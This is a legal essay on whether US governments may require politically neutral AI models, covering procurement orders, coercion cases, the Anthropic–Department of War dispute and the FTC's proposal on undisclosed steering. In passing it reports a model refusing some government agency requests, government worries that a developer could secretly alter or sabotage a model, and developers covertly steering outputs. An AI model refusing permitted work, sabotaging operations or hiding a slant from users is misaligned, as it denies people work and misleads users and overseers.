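These two rulings are compatible because the Fourth Circuit considered what the orders told agencies to do, while the Ninth Circuit considered what agencies had done. Executive Order 14319 would probably survive a facial challenge for the same reason the earlier orders did, but a court might still overturn an agency's rejection of a particular model.

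Another case shows how a challenger might prove an agency's motive. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) relied on ChatGPT's answers to end more than 1,400 grants. The court held that ending grants for their supposed connection to "disfavored ideas" violated the First Amendment, and the staff's blunt prompts helped show that they meant to discriminate. An agency that tests models for ideological content will also leave a record of its prompts and scores, which could show whether it rejected a model because the answers were wrong or because officials disliked the politics.

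A challenge to all three orders is still unresolved. In June 2025, a federal court in California granted part of the injunction requested by the San Francisco AIDS Foundation and other groups, in an order reprinted by Blackstone Today (2025). The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal to wait for *Thakur* and a Supreme Court case (*San Francisco AIDS Foundation v. Trump*, 2026). Both sides filed further briefs on 21 July 2026, including the government's *Supplemental Brief for Appellants* (Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, 2026).

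Cities and counties have also won an appeal over conditions on housing and transport grants, according to the City of San Francisco's *Ninth Circuit Protects Billions in Federal Funding to Cities and Counties*. That dispute was mainly about whether Congress had authorised the conditions, so it does little to help a vendor making a free-speech claim.

### The government's copy and the public product

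Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, based much of his defence of Executive Order 14319 on its limited reach. In the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025), he said that the order lets a company that sells the public a model called "WokeGPT" keep doing so, as long as the model it sells to the government complies. He agreed that nobody has a right to a government contract, but said that companies have a right to seek one without having their First Amendment rights violated. He said it would have been "a huge deal" if the order had excluded companies because of their public models, as some people had feared before Trump signed it.

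The government usually defends wider conditions by arguing that money is fungible. A group that receives a federal grant for approved work has more of its own money left for work the government dislikes. Rozenshtein noted that courts have mostly rejected this as a reason to control the group's other speech. An agency would have the same difficulty arguing that its payments for a neutral model subsidise a partisan one.

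He also accepted that the order would be easier to attack if it changed how models answer the general public. He doubted that it would, partly because a vendor can comply by disclosing its system prompt. A developer can also easily give each customer a different system prompt, whereas it has limited control over what a model learns from the vast amount of text in pre-training.

Suppose an agency complains that a model gives unsolicited opinions on immigration. The vendor adds a line to the government's system prompt telling the model not to give political opinions unless asked. The public version keeps its own prompt, so its answers don't change. This is an easy case under *Alliance for Open Society* because the change affects only what the agency is paying for.

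Adding a line to the system prompt may not be enough. A model can stop stating opinions and still favour one side in the facts it selects or the words it uses, so the agency might insist on retraining. The vendor could retrain a separate copy for the government. It would then have two models to test and update, but the legal position would be much the same as with a system prompt. *Rust* suggests that the government may make the vendor pay for this, since the clinics in that case had to keep their abortion work separate at their own expense.

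The case is harder if the vendor cannot afford a second model and retrains the one that everybody uses. Members of the public would then get different answers because of a federal contract. The government would argue that the contract required nothing of the public product and that retraining it was the vendor's business decision. The vendor would compare itself to the stations in *League of Women Voters*, which could not separate their editorials from their subsidised work. The result would probably depend on evidence about how much a separate copy would cost and whether a system prompt or filter could have met the contract's requirements. A vendor that never tried a separate prompt would have a weak case.

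Rozenshtein's comparison of pre-training with system prompts leaves out post-training, which developers control much more closely than pre-training and usually do once for all customers. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in the same discussion that some of the First Amendment concerns she had seen were about this stage. The discussion also predates the GSA's clause, which covers how vendors train their models as well as how they configure them. Rozenshtein's conclusion still holds if agencies accept configuration alone. An agency would be much harder to defend if it rejected a well-configured copy because it disapproved of how the vendor had trained the shared model.

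Critics expect the order to affect the public as well as the government. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicts that it will promote censorship and degrade access to information online, which could happen only if the order also changed models used outside the government. Government Executive (2025) reported that the policy could affect the whole industry because the government buys so much.

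Some of the best support for this prediction comes from a defender of the order who worked on it with administration officials. He or she writes in City Journal that it creates "powerful incentives for developers to produce unbiased AI models". A challenger would quote this as evidence that the government is trying to use contracts to correct the balance of private speech, which the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* the government may not do by law.

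However, large buyers often influence what sellers offer everyone else, and a court would be unlikely to strike down an ordinary purchase for that reason alone. The critics' case would be much stronger if an official told a vendor that changing only the government's copy was not enough, because that would turn an incentive into a condition of the sale.

### Terms that name one side

Whether a purchase term may single out DEI depends on whose speech the agency is buying. An administration may tell the chatbot on its own website not to promote DEI, just as an earlier one could have told it to promote DEI. If the speech is someone else's, the warning in *Finley* applies, and a term that names only left-leaning ideas begins to look like an attempt to suppress them.

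The wording of the contracts is harder to attack than that of the order. Neither the budget office's instructions nor the GSA's final clause names DEI, so a challenger would have to rely on the order itself, especially the list of objectionable concepts in its opening section. Rozenshtein says that section and the rest of the order read as if two different people had written them, and he suspects that the drafters of the later sections wanted to "quarantine" the first. Diaz's opinion would also help the government, because he refused to read an unstated purpose into the earlier orders.

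An agency could still apply neutral wording unlawfully. Suppose an agency buying a tool to detect fraudulent benefit claims rejects a model because its test output included the claim that systemic racism exists. That claim has nothing to do with fraud. The rejection would resemble *Thakur*, in which the agencies ended grants because of their viewpoint, regardless of the funding programmes' purposes. The same output would be more relevant if the agency were buying a chatbot to explain its civil rights policy to the public.

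The comparison with *Thakur* has limits. The researchers were doing their own work with federal support, whereas a vendor sells the government a tool. The researchers had also already won their grants, while a vendor that loses a competition may have lost for several reasons.

Some critics also object to the truth-seeking principle. Techdirt argues that the First Amendment bars the government from deciding what is true. This is a good argument against a law that binds every developer, but an agency cannot do its work without deciding what is true. A health department has to decide whether vaccines cause autism before it puts a chatbot on its website, and it may require the chatbot to say that they do not. The same power would let an administration that believed otherwise require the opposite answer. The First Amendment would offer little help, so voters and other laws would have to correct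 the mistake.

### Speaking for the government or to it

Agencies use models in different ways, and the government speech doctrine does not fit all of them. Grant lists three considerations for deciding whether speech is the government's:

- whether the government controls it
- whether the government has traditionally used that kind of speech to deliver its messages
- whether the public would reasonably believe that the government endorses it

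Courts do not apply these mechanically.

A chatbot that answers questions about benefits on an agency's website probably qualifies as government speech. It serves the same purpose as a leaflet or telephone helpline, and most users would take its answers as the agency's. The argument is weakest on control, because no official approves the chatbot's answers before users see them, although the agency can write its instructions, test it and switch it off. In two of Grant's examples, by contrast, a state employee had written every word of a stadium announcement, and officials had approved every word of a beef advertising campaign. The case is easier when a model drafts a press release, because an official reads the draft and adopts it.

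When a government analyst asks a model to summarise research on migration, the model is informing the government, and the public may never see the answer, so it would be odd to call it the government's speech. But the agency hardly needs the government speech doctrine here, because it has to be able to choose its own advisers and reference books. It could also cite *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees write as part of their official duties. A report that a contractor's model produces for an agency is similar, though the Court has not extended *Garcetti* to AI vendors.

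Vendors have a better argument when a public body provides a model for other people to use in their own thinking and writing, as when a state university gives its students a chatbot. The most useful recent case for them is *Pernell v. Lamb*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided on 7 July 2026. It concerned Florida's Individual Freedom Act, often called the Stop WOKE Act, which barred public university teachers from endorsing eight concepts about race, sex and national origin, including the concept that a person is inherently racist because of their race. Teachers could criticise these concepts, or discuss them "in an objective manner without endorsement". A university that knowingly failed to correct a violation could lose its performance funding, which was about $73 million at the University of South Florida.

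Florida argued that what professors say in class is the state's own speech because the state pays them. Grant rejected this "salary-for-speech" rule. Florida had never controlled lectures the way governments control their own messages, and she doubted that anyone thinks every professor gives the official view. The state's lawyers had agreed at the hearing that their theory would let a legislature ban negative classroom comments about a governor's administration. The court voted two to one to uphold a preliminary injunction against the law.

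Judge Barbara Lagoa wrote in dissent that a state's authority is greatest in its own classrooms. She argued that the state may decide what professors endorse while teaching its courses, though not what they say in public. A government defending an AI contract would want to use her reasoning, since an agency has at least as strong a claim to decide what its own chatbot endorses.

*Pernell* helps vendors because the majority held that paying for speech does not make it government speech. The Florida law also resembles a neutrality mandate that would let a model explain systemic racism but not affirm it. But Grant relied heavily on academic freedom, which an AI company cannot easily claim, and she limited the decision to universities and colleges.

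The decision may matter most for AI on campuses. Grant accepted that universities control their own courses, so a chemistry department could presumably choose a chatbot that declines to discuss politics. A law barring every university chatbot from endorsing the eight concepts would be much closer to the law she blocked. Challengers would still have to show that it restricted professors' or students' speech, since a chatbot has no academic freedom.

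### Two versions of one clause

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about pensions. The first draft of the contract says, "The model, as deployed for the agency, must not volunteer political opinions."

A clause that bars an agency's chatbot from volunteering political opinions is probably lawful. It describes the product the agency is buying, and the public will take the chatbot's answers as the agency's. The vendor can comply by using a separate system prompt, without changing its consumer chatbot. The term "political opinions" is vague, since an answer about raising the pension age might or might not contain one, but under *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* the government can be vaguer as a buyer than as a regulator. The vendor would have its best chance of a successful challenge if the agency later penalised the model for volunteering left-leaning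 opinions but ignored right-leaning ones, though even that claim would be uncertain because the government may choose a viewpoint for its own speech.

The second draft reads, "The contractor must not offer any customer a model that volunteers political opinions." This would let the agency control the answers the vendor's model gives to a student in Ohio or a magazine that uses it to draft editorials. The agency could justify testing its own copy by arguing that it cannot trust a company that builds opinionated models, particularly if its copy shares their training, but that concern does not justify a rule for every other customer. The clause would almost certainly fail under *Alliance for Open Society* if the model's answers are the company's protected speech. The vendor's freedom to decline the contract would not save the clause, because the groups in that case could also have declined their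 grants.

If a court decided that no one with First Amendment rights speaks through a model, the vendor would lose its best argument against the second draft. The vendor would do better to ask the agency, before signing, to restore the words "as deployed for the agency".

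## Threats, investigations and retaliation

An official who cannot impose a neutrality requirement by statute or contract may be able to get the same result by pressuring a developer in a letter or phone call. The First Amendment limits this too, because it forbids both retaliation and *coercion*, which means threatening a company to make it change what it says. A developer that gives in to a threat may therefore have a coercion claim even if nobody has punished it.

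The biggest case so far about pressure on an AI developer is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The dispute was over military use of Anthropic's models, not their political neutrality, but two federal courts have disagreed about whether officials punished the company for its speech.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

Officials may criticise a chatbot as harshly as they like and ask its developer to change it. The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but its letters mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions and that the local police had its lists. A police officer usually visited one distributor soon afterwards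 to ask what he had done about the books, and the distributor stopped selling them. The Court held that this was informal censorship and that the distributor had not complied voluntarily.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more power, Maria Vullo, who ran the New York agency that supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, she offered to overlook breaches of insurance law by Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Some of the insurance policies were illegal, and Vullo could enforce the law and condemn the NRA, but she could not use her enforcement powers to make insurers punish the NRA for its views.

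In *Vullo*, the Court approved four factors that lower courts had used to tell a threat from an attempt to persuade:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

None of these is decisive, and the Court noted that an official with a lot of power over a company can threaten it subtly. If a senator with no role in procurement calls a chatbot "woke" on television, the developer can ignore it. If the official who renews the developer's contracts makes the same remark in a private meeting, it could be a threat, depending on what else the official says.

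In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had reportedly put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal documents about how they shape their chatbots' answers. Two of the *Vullo* factors clearly favour the companies, because Bailey could enforce Missouri's consumer protection law and had suggested they might be breaking it. He was also objecting to an opinion, since there is no factually correct ranking of presidents on antisemitism.

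Bailey's best defence is that attorneys general routinely request documents, and that asking a company how it produces a ranking is not the same as ordering it to change the ranking. A company that sued would have to show that he wanted different answers and was not only checking whether it had misled its customers.

### Proving that the pressure worked

Missouri had itself accused federal officials of coercion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). With Louisiana and five social media users, it claimed that the White House and several agencies had pressed social media platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked *standing*, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that the officials caused their injuries. The Court did not decide whether anyone had coerced the platforms.

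Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion required detailed evidence of causation. A user had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform to suppress a topic, and that the platform then suppressed that user's posts about it. The platforms had started moderating such posts before most of their contacts with officials, and they had their own reasons for continuing. Because the challengers wanted an injunction, they also had to show that it was likely to happen to them again. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought one user who ran health groups on Facebook had shown enough.

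A user who suspects that officials changed a chatbot's politics would probably find causation even harder to prove. A model's answer about immigration may change because of new training data, a new system prompt or customer complaints, and the user can't see which. The user could claim a right to receive the original answer, but Barrett rejected a broad version of this claim, requiring a listener to have a specific connection to the speaker. A subscriber has some connection to the developer, but would still have to trace the altered answer to a particular official.

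The developer is in a much better position to sue than its users are. It received the threat, and its records should show why it changed the model. But a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply quietly, and then the users who lost the original answers may never learn about the threat.

### Retaliation and investigations

A company that claims retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused that action. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., listed these requirements in Anthropic's case, in an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

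Courts in California and other western states use a slightly different test. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) requires the company to prove that the government's action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor. If the company does, the government must show that it would have acted the same way anyway, not just that it *could* have. This helps vendors, because an agency can nearly always point to some lawful reason for choosing another supplier.

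An investigation can itself be the adverse action in a retaliation claim. In November 2023, Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported that X had shown large companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened an investigation under a state law against deceptive business practices and demanded the group's records. The group sued, saying that its staff had held back stories for fear of provoking him. In May 2025, the D.C. Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against Paxton, ruling that the group did not have to wait for him to go to court to enforce his demand.

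The judge who issued that injunction also blocked a similar investigation by Bailey. In August 2025, a different judge provisionally blocked the Federal Trade Commission's demand for the group's records, finding that the demand was probably retaliatory. The commission has since proposed its policy on steering.

These cases would help an AI company investigated because its chief executive had criticised the government. They would help less if it were investigated for what its chatbot said. Media Matters' staff wrote the article that angered Paxton, so nobody doubted that it was the group's own speech. A company whose chatbot ranked Trump last would first have to persuade the court that the ranking is protected speech.

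### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made surveillance possible in ways existing law did not anticipate. He made similar arguments publicly in a long essay in January 2026 and a New York Times interview in February.

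Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

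The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology" and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. Agencies began complying the same day. The GSA, which also wrote the contract clause on ideological content, suspended Anthropic's models.

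Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. More than 100 of its business customers had contacted it with concerns, and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Anthropic won one early ruling and lost another. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing military procurement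 during an active conflict.

The docket in that case lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians. Another came from Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who considers Executive Order 14319 probably constitutional. His two positions are consistent, because even if the government may choose the terms on which it buys a model, it may not punish a company for criticising those terms.

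### The ruling for Anthropic

Lin held a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including retaliation. The government had argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been speaking publicly about the limits of military AI, a matter of great public concern. She cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on a group's business relationships as merely a commercial matter.

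On causation, Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. She quoted their insults on social media and a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the department had been negotiating in private while making a public example of Anthropic for its criticism. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

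The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying anything publicly. It argued that nobody outside a developer can fully inspect a model, and that a company that disapproves of military operations might hide changes in its next version. Officials said they distrusted Anthropic in particular because a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

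Lin found that these incidents did not justify the punishment. Anthropic had worked to fix the first problem, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation. The company cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new version first. The restrictions had been in place for two years without causing any documented concern about sabotage. Above all, a worry about military systems could not explain a permanent ban covering every federal agency, or an order that stopped military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

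Lin declined to apply *Umbehr*'s more lenient test for contractors' speech because the boycott went far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would have lost under that test too. She left the department free to choose another vendor and did not decide Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination.

### The ruling against Anthropic

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a materially adverse action, but he found no causal connection between them. Although the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, the department had given it a contract and sought to expand the relationship. The department continued to negotiate after Amodei's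 January essay and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

Katsas thought "pungent" language like that in Hegseth's post was seldom a good basis for judging whether an official action was lawful. He also pointed out that the post was mostly about Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses. In his view, the First Amendment did not require the department to keep a contractor it considered a security risk. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the president and the secretary must weigh the risk of a model shutting down during an operation against the risk of one picking the wrong target.

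The statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority also interpreted it broadly, holding that this does not require a bad motive. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing some of what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

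Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the First Amendment question.

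The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute in her case, which covers sabotage by an "adversary". He reviewed only the department's own exclusion of Claude, which a dispute with the department could plausibly explain. Lin also reviewed a boycott and a government-wide ban.

Katsas and Lin disagree about what caused the designation, and the timeline fits both accounts. Amodei's statement of 26 February rejected the contract term and publicly criticised the department, so the punishment a day later could have been for either. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, which supports Katsas's account. Michael's complaint about the press supports Lin's, since a company's press statements should not matter if the only problem is a contract term.

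On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November. In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

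### What the rulings mean for a neutrality demand

Anthropic's contract terms limited what the military could do with Claude, so neither court had to decide whether the government may control a model's opinions. The courts' reasoning still matters to a vendor that refuses to make its model neutral.

Suppose an agency drops a vendor for refusing a neutrality clause. Under Katsas's approach, the agency could say it was responding to the refusal and not to the vendor's speech. That might defeat a retaliation claim, but it would not make the clause lawful. A vendor normally cannot complain about losing a sale because it refused to let the military use its product as the military wished. But if the clause controls the model's output to the public, the vendor can argue that the clause is an unconstitutional condition, and that claim does not depend on the agency's motive.

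The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" may be more worrying for vendors. A developer that trains its model to refuse political requests is also restricting what the model does, and the majority considers the developer's reasons irrelevant. The department would still need to identify a significant national-security risk, which would be difficult if a model only declined to write campaign speeches but easier if it refused to summarise intelligence about a politically sensitive subject. Michael's memorandum had already warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases".

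Officials who want neutral models should also be careful about what they post. Lin treated Trump's and Hegseth's remarks as direct evidence of motive, partly because they appeared in the orders themselves. She contrasted them with a Ninth Circuit case in which a few hostile comments in accompanying talking points did not prove retaliation. An agency that rejects a model after testing it and recording inaccurate answers has a reasonable defence, but a much weaker one if its head announced the rejection by calling the developer's staff left-wing lunatics.

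Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Trade associations had told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

### Control over releases and licences

The government has more leverage over a developer if it can delay a new model or block its sale abroad. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers protected expression. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Neither criticism is evidence that officials have used control over releases to change a model's politics.

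Delay is a particularly effective threat in this industry because a model can lose much of its commercial value within months. It is also hard to challenge. If an agency has published no criteria, a developer cannot easily show that its model waited longer than a rival's because of the answers it gives. The agency may also have a good security reason for the delay that it cannot disclose.

Even a voluntary review can give officials leverage. The commission in *Bantam Books* had no formal power to ban anything, and the Court looked at how distributors would reasonably understand its letters. If a developer believes refusing a review will lead to trouble with an export licence, it may treat an official's comments on its model's politics as instructions.

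Clear rules would protect both agencies and developers. An agency can more easily defend itself against a claim that it punished a developer's views if it evaluates models only for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and gives written reasons for any delay. Those reasons would also give the developer something specific to contest.

### A letter from the licensing agency

Suppose a developer has applied for a licence to sell its model abroad, and the licensing agency writes, "Your model's answers on immigration are biased. Please correct them and tell us within 30 days what you have changed."

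The letter is probably unlawful coercion if the model's answers are protected speech. Although the letter is polite and does not mention the developer's licence application, the agency has great power over the developer, and it goes well beyond expressing an opinion by setting a deadline and demanding a report. The developer would reasonably worry about its application. If the agency added "Your application remains under review", a court would easily find a threat.

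The agency could argue that it was only offering feedback, and that many developers want to know when their models are biased. That argument would be more convincing if the agency had told the developer in writing that the licence did not depend on the developer's reply. The agency might also say that biased answers abroad harm American interests. It would then have to explain how that harm relates to the licensing criteria, and why it asked for different opinions instead of deciding the application.

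If the developer changes its model's answers, it should keep the emails and meeting notes that show why. Those records would let it avoid the main problem in *Murthy*, where the plaintiffs failed to show that government pressure had caused the platforms' decisions. The developer's users would have a much weaker case without the records.

If the developer refuses and the agency denies the licence, the developer could also claim retaliation. The agency would probably cite national security, and a court that followed Katsas might accept this if the agency had raised that concern before it complained about immigration. A concern first raised after the developer's refusal would look much more like a pretext.

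## Consumer-protection law and compelled disclosure

Even where the government may not order a developer to change its model's politics, it can punish the developer for lying about them. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, argues that a hidden political slant can deceive customers. This argument is sound if a company advertises a neutral model and deliberately builds a partisan one, but much weaker if the company never mentioned politics and the FTC has to infer a promise of neutrality from its slogans.

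On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy in place of different rules in every state. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs". According to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), the FTC missed that deadline by almost four months.

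On 1 July, after a 2–0 vote, the agency published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Moriarty points out that the Commission no longer has any members from the opposing party. The FTC accepted comments until 31 July. The Federal Register entry still described the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

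### From a slogan to a violation

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, deception has three elements:

- a representation, omission or practice
- that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably
- and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do

The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was in fact deceived, or that the company had a bad motive.

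In the proposal, the FTC first argues that AI companies have promised the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Its evidence is the companies' advertising, such as xAI calling Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic saying it trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

The FTC then argues that consumers believe this. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that consumers "have no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort a system's outputs. The FTC also cites a Forbes column about Anthropic's research for the claim that users accept more than 90 per cent of answers without checking them.

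In the FTC's view, a company betrays this trust when it steers its model towards an objective that users did not choose and would not expect. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The FTC would treat this the same way whether the developer did it for profit, to shape public opinion or to comply with a state law. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, do not count as steering. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

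A company can keep an unexpected objective for its model if it tells users about it. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. Truthly, the Catholic chatbot, would probably meet this standard already.

Moriarty distinguishes claims *about* a model from claims *by* a model. The FTC's legal analysis covers only claims about models, so a company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes if it does not tell customers otherwise. But the FTC thinks nearly every AI company has told customers otherwise just by selling a tool for solving problems.

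### Finding the promise

Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, wrote some of the most detailed criticism. He supports using Section 5 against AI companies that mislead people. But Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC has skipped steps its own 1983 policy requires.

One problem is that phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" are probably *puffery*, vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes as a factual claim. If an implied promise isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers inferred it. Sayyed would require this evidence for each company separately. The FTC offered no survey, and its figure on fact-checking shows only that people rely on chatbots, not what they believe about how companies train them.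 Someone who trusts a chatbot's medical advice may also expect it to refuse dangerous requests and avoid insulting users.

The FTC concedes that most AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this, so it has to say which objectives would surprise them. It admits in a footnote that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw".

Materiality is a smaller obstacle. The FTC may presume that an express claim matters to buyers, but its 1983 policy calls for "special caution" with some implied claims. Sayyed thinks consumers may plausibly care whether a system is answering their question or promoting a hidden agenda. The FTC could probably prove materiality for a model sold to schools or newsrooms, but it would be harder to prove for a coding assistant that occasionally gives a slanted answer about tariffs.

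If the company made no promise, the FTC would have to argue that its silence was deceptive. The Commission rejected that approach in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe. The Commission said that treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits", and it treated the company's silence as an *unfair* practice instead. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Annoyance at an answer's politics hardly meets that test, which may be why the FTC took no position on unfairness in its AI proposal.

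### Control of opinion under another name

Groups that seldom agree opposed the FTC's proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the agency to withdraw it. The free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about conflicting state laws, but Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer called the plan "algorithmic speech policing" in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026).

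Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make the fullest free-speech objection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with an agency declaring that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They argue that nobody would call that consumer protection. The comparison is persuasive against a promise inferred from the nature of the product, but less so against a specific lie, such as a newspaper telling subscribers that no political party funds it when one does.

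The groups also object to the remedy. The usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, but a company cannot withdraw a promise that the FTC infers from the product's basic purpose. It would have to redesign the model or publish a disclaimer, so a rule about advertising would in practice regulate the model's answers. That would make *Moody v. NetChoice* relevant, in which the Supreme Court said the government may not "un-bias" private speech.

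The FTC's one-sided examples strengthen this objection. They concern "equity", historical injustices, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", while the exemptions cover safety measures that can frustrate a user just as much. Sayyed argues that the FTC should require disclosure of both kinds of steering or of neither, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. He warns that a court could infer that the FTC is using deception law to supervise opinions.

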